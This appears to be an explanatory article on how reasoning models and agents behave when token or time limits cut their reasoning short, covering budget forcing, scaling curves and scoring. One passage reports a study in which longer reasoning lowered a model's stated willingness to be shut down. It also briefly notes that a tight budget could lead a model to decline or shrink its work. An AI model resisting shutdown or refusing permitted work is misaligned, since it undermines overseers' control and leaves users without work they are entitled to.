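# Acting on incomplete reasoning when AI models reach token or time limits

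## What happens when a model reaches its token or time limit?

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3, is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps help with hard questions, but they take time and cost money, so developers limit them. If the model reaches a limit before it reaches a conclusion, the model or the software around it must return nothing, answer anyway, or hand over the unfinished reasoning.

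The stakes are higher when the model is an agent, which works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. Its tools may edit files, send messages or move money, so it can act on unfinished reasoning as well as write something wrong.

### How the text comes about

Language models read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software translates the prompt into a sequence of numbers, each standing for one token in the model's vocabulary. The model uses that sequence to produce new tokens, one after another, and the software turns them back into text. If the text contains a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

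A reasoning model's output has two parts. The reasoning trace (many researchers say "chain of thought") comes first, then a special marker that closes the trace, then the answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, write this as

M(q) → (r, a)

where M is the model, q the question, r = (r₁, r₂, …, r_T) the trace and a the answer. The length T is an outcome of the process. The closing marker is a token like any other, and the trace ends when the model produces it, which nobody can read off the question beforehand. Wu and colleagues ran into this themselves. They wanted to interrupt models at fixed fractions of the trace, such as 30 per cent, and had to let each model finish the problem once to learn where 30 per cent was.

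Reasoning length varies widely between requests. OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer when they start experimenting. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a Claude model may answer a simple factual question without a reasoning trace and produce a long one for a tricky debugging task in the same conversation. Developers who set a limit therefore have to guess how many tokens each request will need.

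Generating tokens also takes time. On the programming problems that Wu and colleagues used, the open model GPT-OSS needed more than six minutes on average. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A token budget is a limit on the tokens a model may use for one response or a whole task.

### The limits in use

Developers have six main ways to hold this work down:

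- The cap on a single response sets a maximum number of tokens for trace and answer together.
- The cap on reasoning applies to the trace alone and leaves room for an answer.
- The effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, steers how much the model reasons without fixing a number.
- The task budget is a token allowance for a whole agent task, and the model can see how much of it remains.
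- The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, input and output together.
- The clock ends a run after a set time, however many tokens the model has used.

Some of these limits are hard, meaning the server enforces them regardless of what the model was about to write. Others only influence the model. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Claude still reasons about sufficiently difficult problems at low effort.

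According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a hard cap on the response does not change how much reasoning the model plans to do. A tight cap therefore cuts off the end of the same trace. Google recommends a lower effort level to anyone who wants to save money or time without truncating responses. For responses that have been truncated, Anthropic recommends raising the cap if the request needed the reasoning and lowering the effort if it did not.

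A cap on one response does little to limit an agent's total token use, because the agent may need hundreds of responses to finish a task. A task budget covers all of those responses. In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens audits a code repository for security problems. Its three requests use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens, leaving 81,000. The text that tools send back also counts against the budget, so a long log file leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) describes a comparable feature in OpenAI's Codex, in which a user sets a goal and the agent keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or exhausts its token budget.

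A run can continue even after its context window fills up. Bolin explains that once a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. This process, called compaction, frees up space but can lose detail.

Of all the limits, a time limit is the least closely tied to how much a model reasons. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, gives an example that allows 15 minutes for each test problem and 3 minutes for any single command. An agent may spend some of those 15 minutes waiting for a busy server or for a person to approve a step, so it can run out of time after very little reasoning. For this reason, the software offers a second timer that excludes most waiting. It can also limit the number of messages or the cost of a run.

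### Four endings

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an agent to handle disputed payments. A customer requests a $180 refund for a parcel they say never arrived. The agent has fetched the order, the courier's tracking record and the shop's refund rules, and it can issue refunds. The tracking record contains a photo of the parcel on a doorstep with the wrong house number. Further down, it shows that the courier picked the parcel up again and delivered it the next day, and that the customer signed for it. The shop should therefore refuse the refund, but an agent that reaches its token or time limit after reading only as far as the photo has good grounds to pay.

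Suppose the agent needs 3,000 tokens of reasoning to work through all this. If nothing interrupts it, it reaches the signature, checks the refund rules, closes its trace and declines the refund with reasons. This is a natural stop, meaning that the model itself ended the trace. A natural stop doesn't guarantee quality. Bolin notes that the closing message of a Codex turn signals that the work is complete from the agent's perspective, but an agent can also close its trace at the photo and overlook the signature, even when it is far from any limit.

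Suppose the shop has capped each response at 2,000 tokens. The server stops the model in the middle of the trace, a little after the photo, and the shop gets no answer. OpenAI warns developers that a response can reach the cap before any visible text appears, and that they still pay for the input and reasoning tokens. The response comes back with the status "incomplete". If the model had reached the cap slightly later, during the answer, the shop would have received a fragment. Either way, the dispute stays open, no money moves, and the shop's software has to detect the failure and either retry with a higher cap or pass the case to a person.

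A forced answer can occur when the cap applies to the reasoning rather than the response. Suppose the shop runs an open model on its own servers and caps its reasoning at 2,000 tokens. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, part of the manual for a widely used program for running models, describes the steps. The server counts tokens from the start of the trace and, at the cap, makes the model produce the marker that closes the trace. The operator can have a phrase inserted just before the marker, such as "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now." The model then writes its answer from the unfinished trace. The shop's trace ends at the wrong house number, so the agent approves the refund and explains that the courier left the parcel at another address.

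Wu and colleagues call this a hard interrupt and write it as

M(q, r₍:X₎, i) → (∅, a′)

The model receives the question q, the trace up to the cut-off point X and an interruption i. It adds no further reasoning, which the empty set represents, and gives an answer a′ that may differ from the answer a it would have reached without the interruption. The interruption can be just the closing marker, in which case the model may still include a few steps of working in its answer. It can also be the marker followed by the start of an answer in a fixed format, which leaves no room for those steps. Controlling the length of reasoning from outside in this way is called budget forcing. The term also covers software that makes the model reason for longer by blocking its attempt to end its trace.

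Forced answers of this type happen mostly with open models. Under Anthropic's current guidance, developers do not set a token budget for reasoning. Wu and colleagues could not run their main tests on closed models because the companies' interfaces do not let anyone interrupt a trace midway.

The last ending depends on the agent being warned before it runs out of tokens. If the shop has given it a task budget, the agent receives a running countdown and can wrap up in time. Anthropic recommends task budgets to developers who want the model to summarise its findings and report progress as the budget runs low, rather than stop in the middle of an action. The agent would then send the shop a short, accurate note instead of a decision, explaining that the delivery photo shows a different house number, the rest of the tracking record is still unread, no refund has gone out, and a person should take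 over.

A warning does not always lead to an orderly finish. The task budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would do more damage than finishing it, so the hard cap on each response still applies. Anthropic also cautioned in a June 2026 version of the same guide that a budget far too small for the task could lead the model to decline the work or drastically reduce its scope. Some warnings also don't ask for a report. Wu and colleagues define a soft interrupt as an instruction such as "Please answer faster", after which the model may keep reasoning. An agent that gets this message just after the photo might hurry through the remaining entries and find the signature, or it might approve the refund sooner.

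### When a forced answer looks finished

The main risk in acting on cut-off reasoning is that a forced answer can look exactly like a finished one. This is likely because of how the reasoning cap works. In NVIDIA's version, described in *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, a component forces the closing marker and then switches itself off, and "generation continues normally". The model then writes an ordinary answer in complete sentences. The shop's refund notice gives a reason taken from a real document, and nothing in the wording shows that the agent never read the next entry.

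Someone who read the reasoning trace might notice that it was cut off, but a clerk or a customer will usually see only the answer. Some features that make forced answers more pleasant also make the cutoff harder to notice. NVIDIA's software lets the model exceed its budget by up to a tenth to finish the current sentence, and vLLM can insert a phrase that gives the trace a proper last line. Stop codes, the short labels that report why a response ended, may not help either, because the answer itself finished normally.

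An empty response is useless to the shop, but nobody will mistake it for a decision. A forced answer may well be useful. If the agent had already reached the signature and was only checking its work when it hit the limit, stopping it would have saved tokens without changing the answer. But the refund notice reads equally well whether or not the agent reached the signature.

Harm can occur at three points. The first is the answer, which may be wrong because the missing part of the trace contained a fact it depended on. A wrong answer does the shop little harm as long as it remains a draft.

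The agent may then act on the unfinished output. The British institute's testing software takes whatever output exists when a run hits its limit and scores it, nearly always as incorrect. In a test, this lowers the score. If the shop's software also accepts unfinished output and lets the agent call the refund tool, the shop loses $180 and has to ask the customer for the money back. The same problem is harder to notice in long tasks, where a forced answer at one step ("the parcel went to the wrong house") enters the agent's history and the agent builds on it in later steps as an established fact.

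Finally, the receiver may not learn that the reasoning was incomplete. A clerk could read the rest of the tracking record in a minute, but has no reason to unless told that the agent stopped halfway through it. This is also true when the forced answer is correct, and each correct answer gives the staff another reason to approve the next refund without reading it.

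## How much does more reasoning improve accuracy, and where does the gain end?

Cutting a reasoning trace short reduces accuracy only if the missing part would have improved the answer, as it often would on hard problems. Models solve more of these problems when they can use more tokens, and accuracy can keep improving over a very wide range of token budgets. The gain ends at a point that depends on the task and the model, and beyond that point some models abandon correct answers they had already reached.

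### From o1 to budgets of millions of tokens

By 2022, researchers had found that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps first. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model trained to do this at length, and showed that its accuracy rose with the computation it used per question, a relationship researchers call test-time scaling. That year, Snell and colleagues found that extra computation at answer time can improve results more than using a larger model. OpenAI did not publish its method, and many groups tried to replicate it, as Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues recount in *s1* (2025). DeepSeek matched o1 in January 2025 with R1, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. R1 learned to write longer traces during this training.

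A model can use extra tokens to write one longer trace (sequential scaling) or to make several separate attempts, from which the software picks the most common or best answer (parallel scaling). A cut-off interferes with sequential scaling.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents kept improving as their budgets rose to tens of millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which builds on results from March 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. Around 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only at budgets above 10 million tokens. On one exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million. AISI also estimated the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that the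 best models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. AISI's curves also show more than the effect of reasoning, because agents use tokens for tool calls and fresh attempts too.

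More reasoning can improve accuracy just as much when the model has no tools. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The model answered 0.3 per cent of questions correctly with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 78.8 per cent with a limit of 64,000.

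Many studies of test-time scaling report a roughly log-linear relationship, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In symbols,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(tokens)

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same b points, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens buys no more accuracy than going from 1,000 to 10,000 did. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a plateau past some number of tokens for models from every release period it covers. This is compatible with AISI's still-rising curves if the plateau comes later for newer models. AISI's comparison points that way, as older models gained less from large budgets than newer ones did.

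### Budget forcing in s1

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest way to reproduce o1's behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. They chose the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality. They called the result s1-32B and introduced budget forcing to control the length of its traces.

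To shorten a trace, the software forces the closing marker at the token limit, as in the refund example, and can add the words "Final Answer:" to make the model start its answer. To lengthen a trace, the software blocks the model's own closing marker and writes "Wait" in its place, and the model continues reasoning. The software can repeat this several times. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the word and found the third.

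On the 2024 AIME, s1-32B scored 50 per cent without intervention and 57 per cent with "Wait" added repeatedly. This is the paper's best-known result, but the test has only 30 problems, so the model went from 15 correct answers to 17. The gain flattened at about six "Wait"s, and blocking the closing marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word mattered slightly at most. With two extensions, "Wait" raised the score to 53.3 per cent, while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" left it at 50, a difference of one problem.

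Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with four other ways of controlling length. In the table below, "control" is the share of runs in which the model kept to the intended length.

| Method | How it sets the length | Control | Best AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | Software cuts or extends the trace | 100% | 56.7% |
| Token target | The prompt gives a maximum number of tokens | 40% | 40.0% |
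| Step target | The prompt gives a maximum number of steps | 60% | 36.7% |
| Short or long | The prompt asks for brief or long reasoning | 50% | 36.7% |
| Rejection sampling | Software redraws responses until one fits the limit | 100% | 40.0% |

The prompts failed because the model could not count its own tokens reliably, and when it had to use fewer steps it wrote longer ones. Rejection sampling, which discards responses over the limit, always kept to it, but accuracy fell as the limit rose. Muennighoff and colleagues explain that in short responses the model tends to have been on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. A long response can therefore be a sign that the model has made mistakes as well as a means to a better answer, which makes many of the later results harder to interpret.

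### What "Wait" does in other models

The rising accuracy curve in the s1 paper combines the effects of cutting responses short and extending them. Guojun Wu (2025) separated the two in *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, which tested s1 and four other models on the 2024 AIME. Wu first cut responses at ever lower limits, then extended them with "Wait". Cutting produced a smooth curve in all four models that Wu could cut, including two that had never trained on long reasoning traces. Extending produced no consistent rise. Most of s1's curve therefore measures how much accuracy a model loses when a limit stops it early, and is weak evidence that a model gains accuracy by reasoning past its natural stop. DeepSeek R1 reached its high scores differently, by learning in training to use more tokens before stopping.

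Adding "Wait" often left the answer unchanged. After the first "Wait", the distilled version of R1 that Wu tested (a smaller model trained on R1's output) kept its answer in 98.9 per cent of cases, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 kept its answer in 85 per cent of cases after the first "Wait", and after the second it repeated its previous response word for word in 86.7 per cent, sometimes after writing that it would re-check the problem. Qwen2.5-72B improved the most of the four models, from 15.6 to 18.9 per cent after two "Wait"s. Raising the randomness of the models' output reduced the repetition but usually lowered accuracy.

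Tests on other models are similarly mixed. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports one of the better results for "Wait". A 7-billion-parameter model with special training benefited from two, four and six extensions, but its accuracy dipped at eight. A version with more conventional training got worse throughout. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), forced extension left the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model largely unchanged and could lower that of a 70-billion one. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that a small distilled R1 model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell steadily as repeated "Wait"s pushed it from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000. The extra tokens often overwrote useful partial work instead of extending it. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, compared model families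 and found that the method helps only in some cases.

The gain also depends on how the model was trained. Zavidnyi and colleagues added "Wait" up to four times to the reasoning of a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4,000-token cap. With 64,000 tokens available, this did not improve accuracy on AIME, but it raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on a graduate-level science test and 5.0 points on programming problems.

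One reason for the loops may be that a "wait" makes another more likely. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses by a small distilled R1 model that contained no "wait" and inserted one. The probability of another "wait" rose a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Across some 6,000 responses from the same model, wrong ones contained twice as many words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" as correct ones. Hard questions could produce both the words and the errors, so this alone doesn't show that the words cause errors. When Ding and colleagues suppressed the words, accuracy on a standard mathematics test barely changed and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues report the same for five series of R1-style models, whose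 traces shrank by up to 27 to 51 per cent without a loss of usefulness.

AISI's agents can use extra tokens to run a program, see that it fails and try something else. By contrast, adding "Wait" gives a model no new information, so the model can only go over what it has already written.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added "Wait" to the reasoning of three distilled R1 models to keep them going well past the point where they would have stopped. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3 per cent as the average reached almost 16,000. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models, on both easy and hard mathematics.

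Their explanation is that extra reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. To show how variety could first help and then hurt, they treat answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_π and variance σ_π², and the reward for an answer follows another, with mean μ_r and variance σ_r². The expected reward is then

E[r] = 1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²)) · exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²)))

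Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum at σ_r² + σ_π² = (μ_r − μ_π)². If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, more spread helps up to that point because some answers land near the target by luck, even if the reasoning hasn't improved. Any extra spread hurts if the typical answer is already close.

Ghosal and colleagues found that the smallest model's answers became more varied with each added "Wait", and that the increase was steep in the range where accuracy fell. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because answers to mathematics problems are right or wrong rather than points on a continuous scale. They also found that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, a majority vote over several independent traces gave up to 22 per cent higher accuracy than one extended trace.

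Accuracy can fall with longer reasoning even when nobody prevents the model from stopping. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on tasks designed so that longer reasoning might make them do worse. In the controlled setup, they asked for more or less reasoning, using phrases such as "think harder" and stated token budgets. In the natural setup, they set no reasoning length, collected five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

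In one simple counting task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100 per cent of the time with little or no reasoning, but 85 to 90 per cent with long traces. With five irrelevant statements in the natural setup, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest responses to 30 per cent in its longest. In the traces, models consider the simple answer and then return to the distractions. When the distractions were snippets of Python code instead, Opus 4 dropped to about 80 per cent, but OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning in the controlled setup.

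In a second task, models had to predict students' grades from real data on their habits. The best predictor was hours of study, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse in their longer responses when reasoning length was not controlled. These responses often tested hypotheses needlessly and second-guessed sound deductions. Results on the puzzles were mixed when reasoning length was controlled.

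Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 per cent. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

These experiments show that inverse scaling happens, but not how common it is in ordinary use. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke it, and accuracy did not fall with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. The largest drops come from the natural setup, in which a model may have written more because it was already having trouble with the problem. The controlled setup is better evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, but its effects were generally smaller and less consistent. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle distractions better.

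### Why a smooth average does not make a cut-off answer safe

Test-time scaling curves are averages over many questions. Let p_q(b) be the probability that a model answers question q correctly with a budget of b tokens. For a test of N questions, the average is

A(b) = (1/N) · Σ p_q(b)

A(b) can rise smoothly even if no individual answer improves gradually with more tokens. Suppose each question has a threshold T_q, and the model always fails with a smaller token budget and always succeeds with a budget of T_q or more. A(b) is then the share of questions whose threshold is at or below b. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, A(b) follows the log-linear formula exactly. AISI offers a similar explanation for its own smooth curves, in which each larger budget lets the model solve another group of tasks.

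The AIME results of Zavidnyi and colleagues for the original Qwen3.5-4B come close to this picture.

| Token limit | Responses cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 9.2% |
| 16,000 | 67% | 34.2% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 65.4% |
| 64,000 | 7% | 78.8% |

Up to 32,000 tokens, the model got roughly as many questions right as it finished, and accuracy rose mainly because more traces reached their natural stop. At 16,000 tokens it scored 34 per cent because it had finished about a third of the questions and had no answer for most of the rest. Forcing an answer at the limit, which these runs didn't do, would have recovered some of the lost points.

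Real questions have no fixed amount of reasoning after which a model's answer stays correct. Guojun Wu describes two problems whose results changed as s1 reasoned longer. After one "Wait" it solved only the first, and after two it solved only the second, so its average stayed the same. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while gains and losses cancel out, and it can rise even as the model goes from right to wrong on some questions. Wu also found that s1 could still answer some questions correctly with only a third of its original output, because long traces often reach the answer early and then check it. A limit might even stop the model before it abandons a correct answer. Average accuracy doesn't show which of these cases applies to a particular answer.

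AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would need for the same task. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and the questions it cuts off aren't a random sample. The online shop from the earlier example could easily miss this if it looked only at overall accuracy. Suppose its agent handles 100 disputes with a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens each. In 90 of them it stops naturally and makes the right decision 87 times. In the other 10 the software cuts off the trace and forces an answer, which is right 4 times. The agent's overall accuracy is 91 per cent, but its accuracy on the cut-off disputes is only 40 per cent.

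Now suppose the shop raises the cap from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens and the agent gets all 10 of the long disputes right. Overall accuracy rises from 91 to 97 per cent. Under the lower cap, the shop wrongly decides most disputes that take more than 2,000 tokens to work through. A manager who looks only at the average could miss this and keep the lower cap, because a six-point gain may seem modest for a cap 50 per cent larger.

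## Is half-finished reasoning worse than none?

The online shop could raise the cap to deal with its cut-off disputes, or it could turn reasoning off. Many current models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and an answer without one uses far fewer tokens. In some experiments, models did much better without reasoning than with reasoning that a limit had cut off, mostly because the trace used up the tokens the model needed for its answer. When the software made room for an answer, partial traces helped on average with hard questions, although they also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

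### When the trace and the answer share a budget

*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model whose reasoning can be turned on or off, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. A single token cap covered both the reasoning and the answer. At 512 tokens, the model solved 93.1 per cent of the problems with reasoning off and 56.9 per cent with it on. At 256 tokens, it solved 87.5 per cent with reasoning off and 18.0 per cent with it on.

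With reasoning off, the model still used 152 tokens on average for problems whose answer is a single number, so most of those tokens must have gone into a short worked solution. The experiment therefore compares a brief solution that fits under the cap with a long one that often doesn't.

To see where the loss comes from, let L be the number of tokens the model would use on a question if nothing stopped it, and let F(b) be the share of questions for which L is no larger than the budget b. The model answers these questions with accuracy α_c (c for "complete") and the others with accuracy α_t (t for "truncated"). Every question belongs to one group or the other, so

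accuracy(b) = F(b) · α_c + (1 − F(b)) · α_t

At 512 tokens, 37.4 per cent of traces finished. The model was right on 99.0 per cent of these and on 31.8 per cent of the rest:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%

The formula is an accounting identity, so its result matches the measured score whatever caused the errors. It becomes a prediction only when someone uses accuracies from one token budget to estimate the score at another. Nie and colleagues did this for five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Using accuracies from 512 tokens, they came within 0.8 points of the score at 2,048. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, a similar prediction missed by about 12 points because accuracy on cut-off traces doubled between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

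Easy questions tend to produce short traces, so they are overrepresented among the traces that finish within 512 tokens. Letting every trace finish would therefore not necessarily raise accuracy to the 99.0 per cent seen in that group.

Still, difficulty can't explain why the model did so badly on the questions where its reasoning was cut off. Even if, with reasoning off, it solved all of the 37.4 per cent of questions whose traces finished, it must have solved at least (93.1 − 37.4) / 62.6, or 89 per cent, of the others to reach its total of 93.1 per cent. With cut-off reasoning it solved only 31.8 per cent of those others, most of which it would have solved if it had never started a long trace.

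Reasoning becomes worthwhile once enough traces finish. Setting the two accuracies equal gives the share that must finish at the crossover budget b*, where A₀ is the accuracy without reasoning:

F(b*) = (A₀ − α_t) / (α_c − α_t)

With the values at 512 tokens, this comes to (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or 91 per cent. At 2,048 tokens, about 93 per cent of traces finished and the two modes were equally accurate, but reasoning used an average of 744 tokens per problem, compared with 153 without it.

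On harder tests, the model needs a higher token limit before reasoning improves its score, because the traces are longer. On MATH-500, it scored 68.4 per cent without reasoning and 54.8 per cent with it at 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 68.6 per cent without reasoning and 71.0 per cent with it. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reasoning began to help between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on average, but it still lowered the score at 2,048 on one task that involves judgements about causes.

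Nie and colleagues also conclude that larger models lose more, but the difference between generations seems to matter more than size. At 512 tokens, reasoning lowered the GSM8K score of Qwen3-8B by 36 points and that of Qwen3.5-27B, which is both larger and newer, by 77. Qwen3.5-9B, which is barely larger than Qwen3-8B, lost 78 points, while Qwen3-32B lost only 38 in a small test with 120 problems. The typical trace was almost twice as long in Qwen3.5-9B as in Qwen3-8B, so a cap that suited the older model could cut off most of the newer one's reasoning.

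### How the scoring treats cut-off responses

Many of the cut-off responses on GSM8K contained no final answer, yet the model got credit for 31.8 per cent of them. This was possible because the scoring software took the last number in the text when it found no answer in a box or after a label such as "Final answer:". A response that broke off just after the right result would count as correct, and so would one whose last intermediate number happened to match.

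Nie and colleagues report that the score at 512 tokens falls below 6 per cent without this help. Losing the cut-off traces can't explain the whole drop, because the finished ones contribute 37 points by themselves. The figure fits a stricter rule that accepts only responses with an explicit final-answer label, since 6.1 per cent of responses had one and 93.8 per cent of those were right. The same run therefore scores about 6 per cent if only labelled answers count, 37 per cent if all finished responses count, and 57 per cent if last numbers are included too.

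The same issue affects a result about GPT-5. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) gave language models simple formal tasks of increasing size, with 128 examples at each size. They rated a task easy if a model solved at least 90 per cent of the largest examples. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size, but binary addition was an exception, along with some others. Its responses also ran out of tokens most often on addition, and those responses counted as wrong.

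The way cut-off responses are scored could change whether a task seems hard or easy for a model. Suppose a model attempts 128 additions, hits the limit on 30 and gets 90 of the other 98 right. Its score is 70 per cent if the cut-off responses count as wrong, which makes addition seem hard, but 92 per cent if they are left out, which makes it seem easy.

Altabaa and colleagues tried both rules, and no rating changed. GPT-5's finished answers also fell short of 90 per cent, so running out of tokens doesn't fully explain its trouble with addition. Without this check, it would have been equally plausible that GPT-5 can't reliably add long binary numbers or that it just needs more tokens to do so.

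Leaving out cut-off responses also biases the results, because it removes the questions on which the model reasoned longest. Developers should count these responses as wrong if they want to know how often a system gives a right answer within its budget. Researchers who want to know what the model can do need the score with cut-off responses counted as wrong, the score without them, and the number cut off.

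### Giving the answer its own budget

An obvious way to keep the trace from using up the answer's tokens is to reserve some for the answer. Nie and colleagues built a procedure that does this in up to three steps. The model first tries a question with reasoning off and a small budget. If it doesn't finish, it starts again with reasoning on and a larger budget. If the limit cuts off the trace, another pass with reasoning off reads the partial trace and writes an answer from its own budget. They compared this procedure with a version that has no separate answer pass.

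Only questions with cut-off traces can benefit from the last step, so the expected gain is

gain = (1 − F(b)) · (α_e − α_t)

where α_e is the accuracy of the separate answer pass on cut-off traces. The gain should shrink as the budget grows and more traces finish. On MATH-500, the separate pass raised accuracy from 55.0 to 67.2 per cent with 2,048 reasoning tokens, but only from 71.8 to 74.0 per cent with 4,096. Allowing more tokens for the answer and a retry when no clear answer appeared brought the second figure to 78.8 per cent.

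Cut-off traces often contained enough to answer the question. In a trial on 200 of the MATH-500 problems, a 4,096-token limit cut off 64 traces. Searching those traces for an answer gave the right one in 37.5 per cent, while a separate pass over them was right in 68.8 per cent. The advantage may be smaller than this suggests, because the procedure gained 12 points across the 200 problems but 2 points on the full set at the same reasoning budget. The separate pass also takes extra computation to reread the trace.

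Giving the model separate space for an answer recovered only part of the loss. In another test on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens for reasoning and up to 256 more for an answer with reasoning off. It solved 67.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 18.0 per cent when 256 tokens had to cover both. But it solved 87.0 per cent when it answered within 256 tokens without a reasoning trace. The separate budget therefore recovered about 50 of the 69 percentage points lost, and a lack of space can't explain the remaining 19.

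One reason seems to be that Qwen3-8B stated a result straight after the unfinished trace, when it could have used the remaining tokens to solve the problem from the beginning. The two passes together averaged 263 tokens, and traces limited to 256 tokens averaged 255, so the answer pass wrote only about 8 tokens, compared with 147 without a trace.

Nie and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a third run, which was meant to reserve the last 256 of 512 tokens for the answer. It scored no better than a run without a reserve. But the two runs also have the same average length and the same share of responses at the cap, which would be very unlikely if the reserve had worked as intended, so the third run is weak evidence.

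### Larger losses on competition problems

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest losses from cut-off reasoning. The researchers asked four models either to answer directly or to reason first, and measured how many tokens each used without a limit. They then capped output at 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of that length and tested the models on AIME problems.

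At half its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53 per cent of the problems when it answered directly and 17 per cent when it reasoned. At 30 per cent of its usual length, it solved 47 per cent directly and 7 per cent with reasoning. Grok 4.1 did much better, solving 83 per cent with a tenth of its usual reasoning length and 97 per cent with 70 per cent of it. Su and colleagues suggest that a cut-off trace can mislead a model because it leaves quantities undefined and arguments unfinished, and the model then invents a conclusion that may contradict them.

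The experiment was probably small. Su and colleagues don't say how many problems they used, but the percentages they report for these tests all fit a set of 30, the size of one year's AIME. In that case, DeepSeek would have solved 16 problems without reasoning (approximate 95 per cent confidence interval 36 to 70 per cent) and 5 with cut-off reasoning (7 to 34 per cent). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be very different from 36 points.

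The caps also make the comparison hard to interpret, because each one depends on how much the model writes in that condition. Half of a direct answer is far shorter than half of a reasoning trace, so DeepSeek did worse with cut-off reasoning even though its cap was probably much larger. This counts against cut-off reasoning, but the label "no reasoning" is also doubtful. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000 and takes only a few tokens, so if DeepSeek had written nothing else, halving its output would often have destroyed the answer. It probably did some working in that condition too, as Qwen3-8B did on GSM8K.

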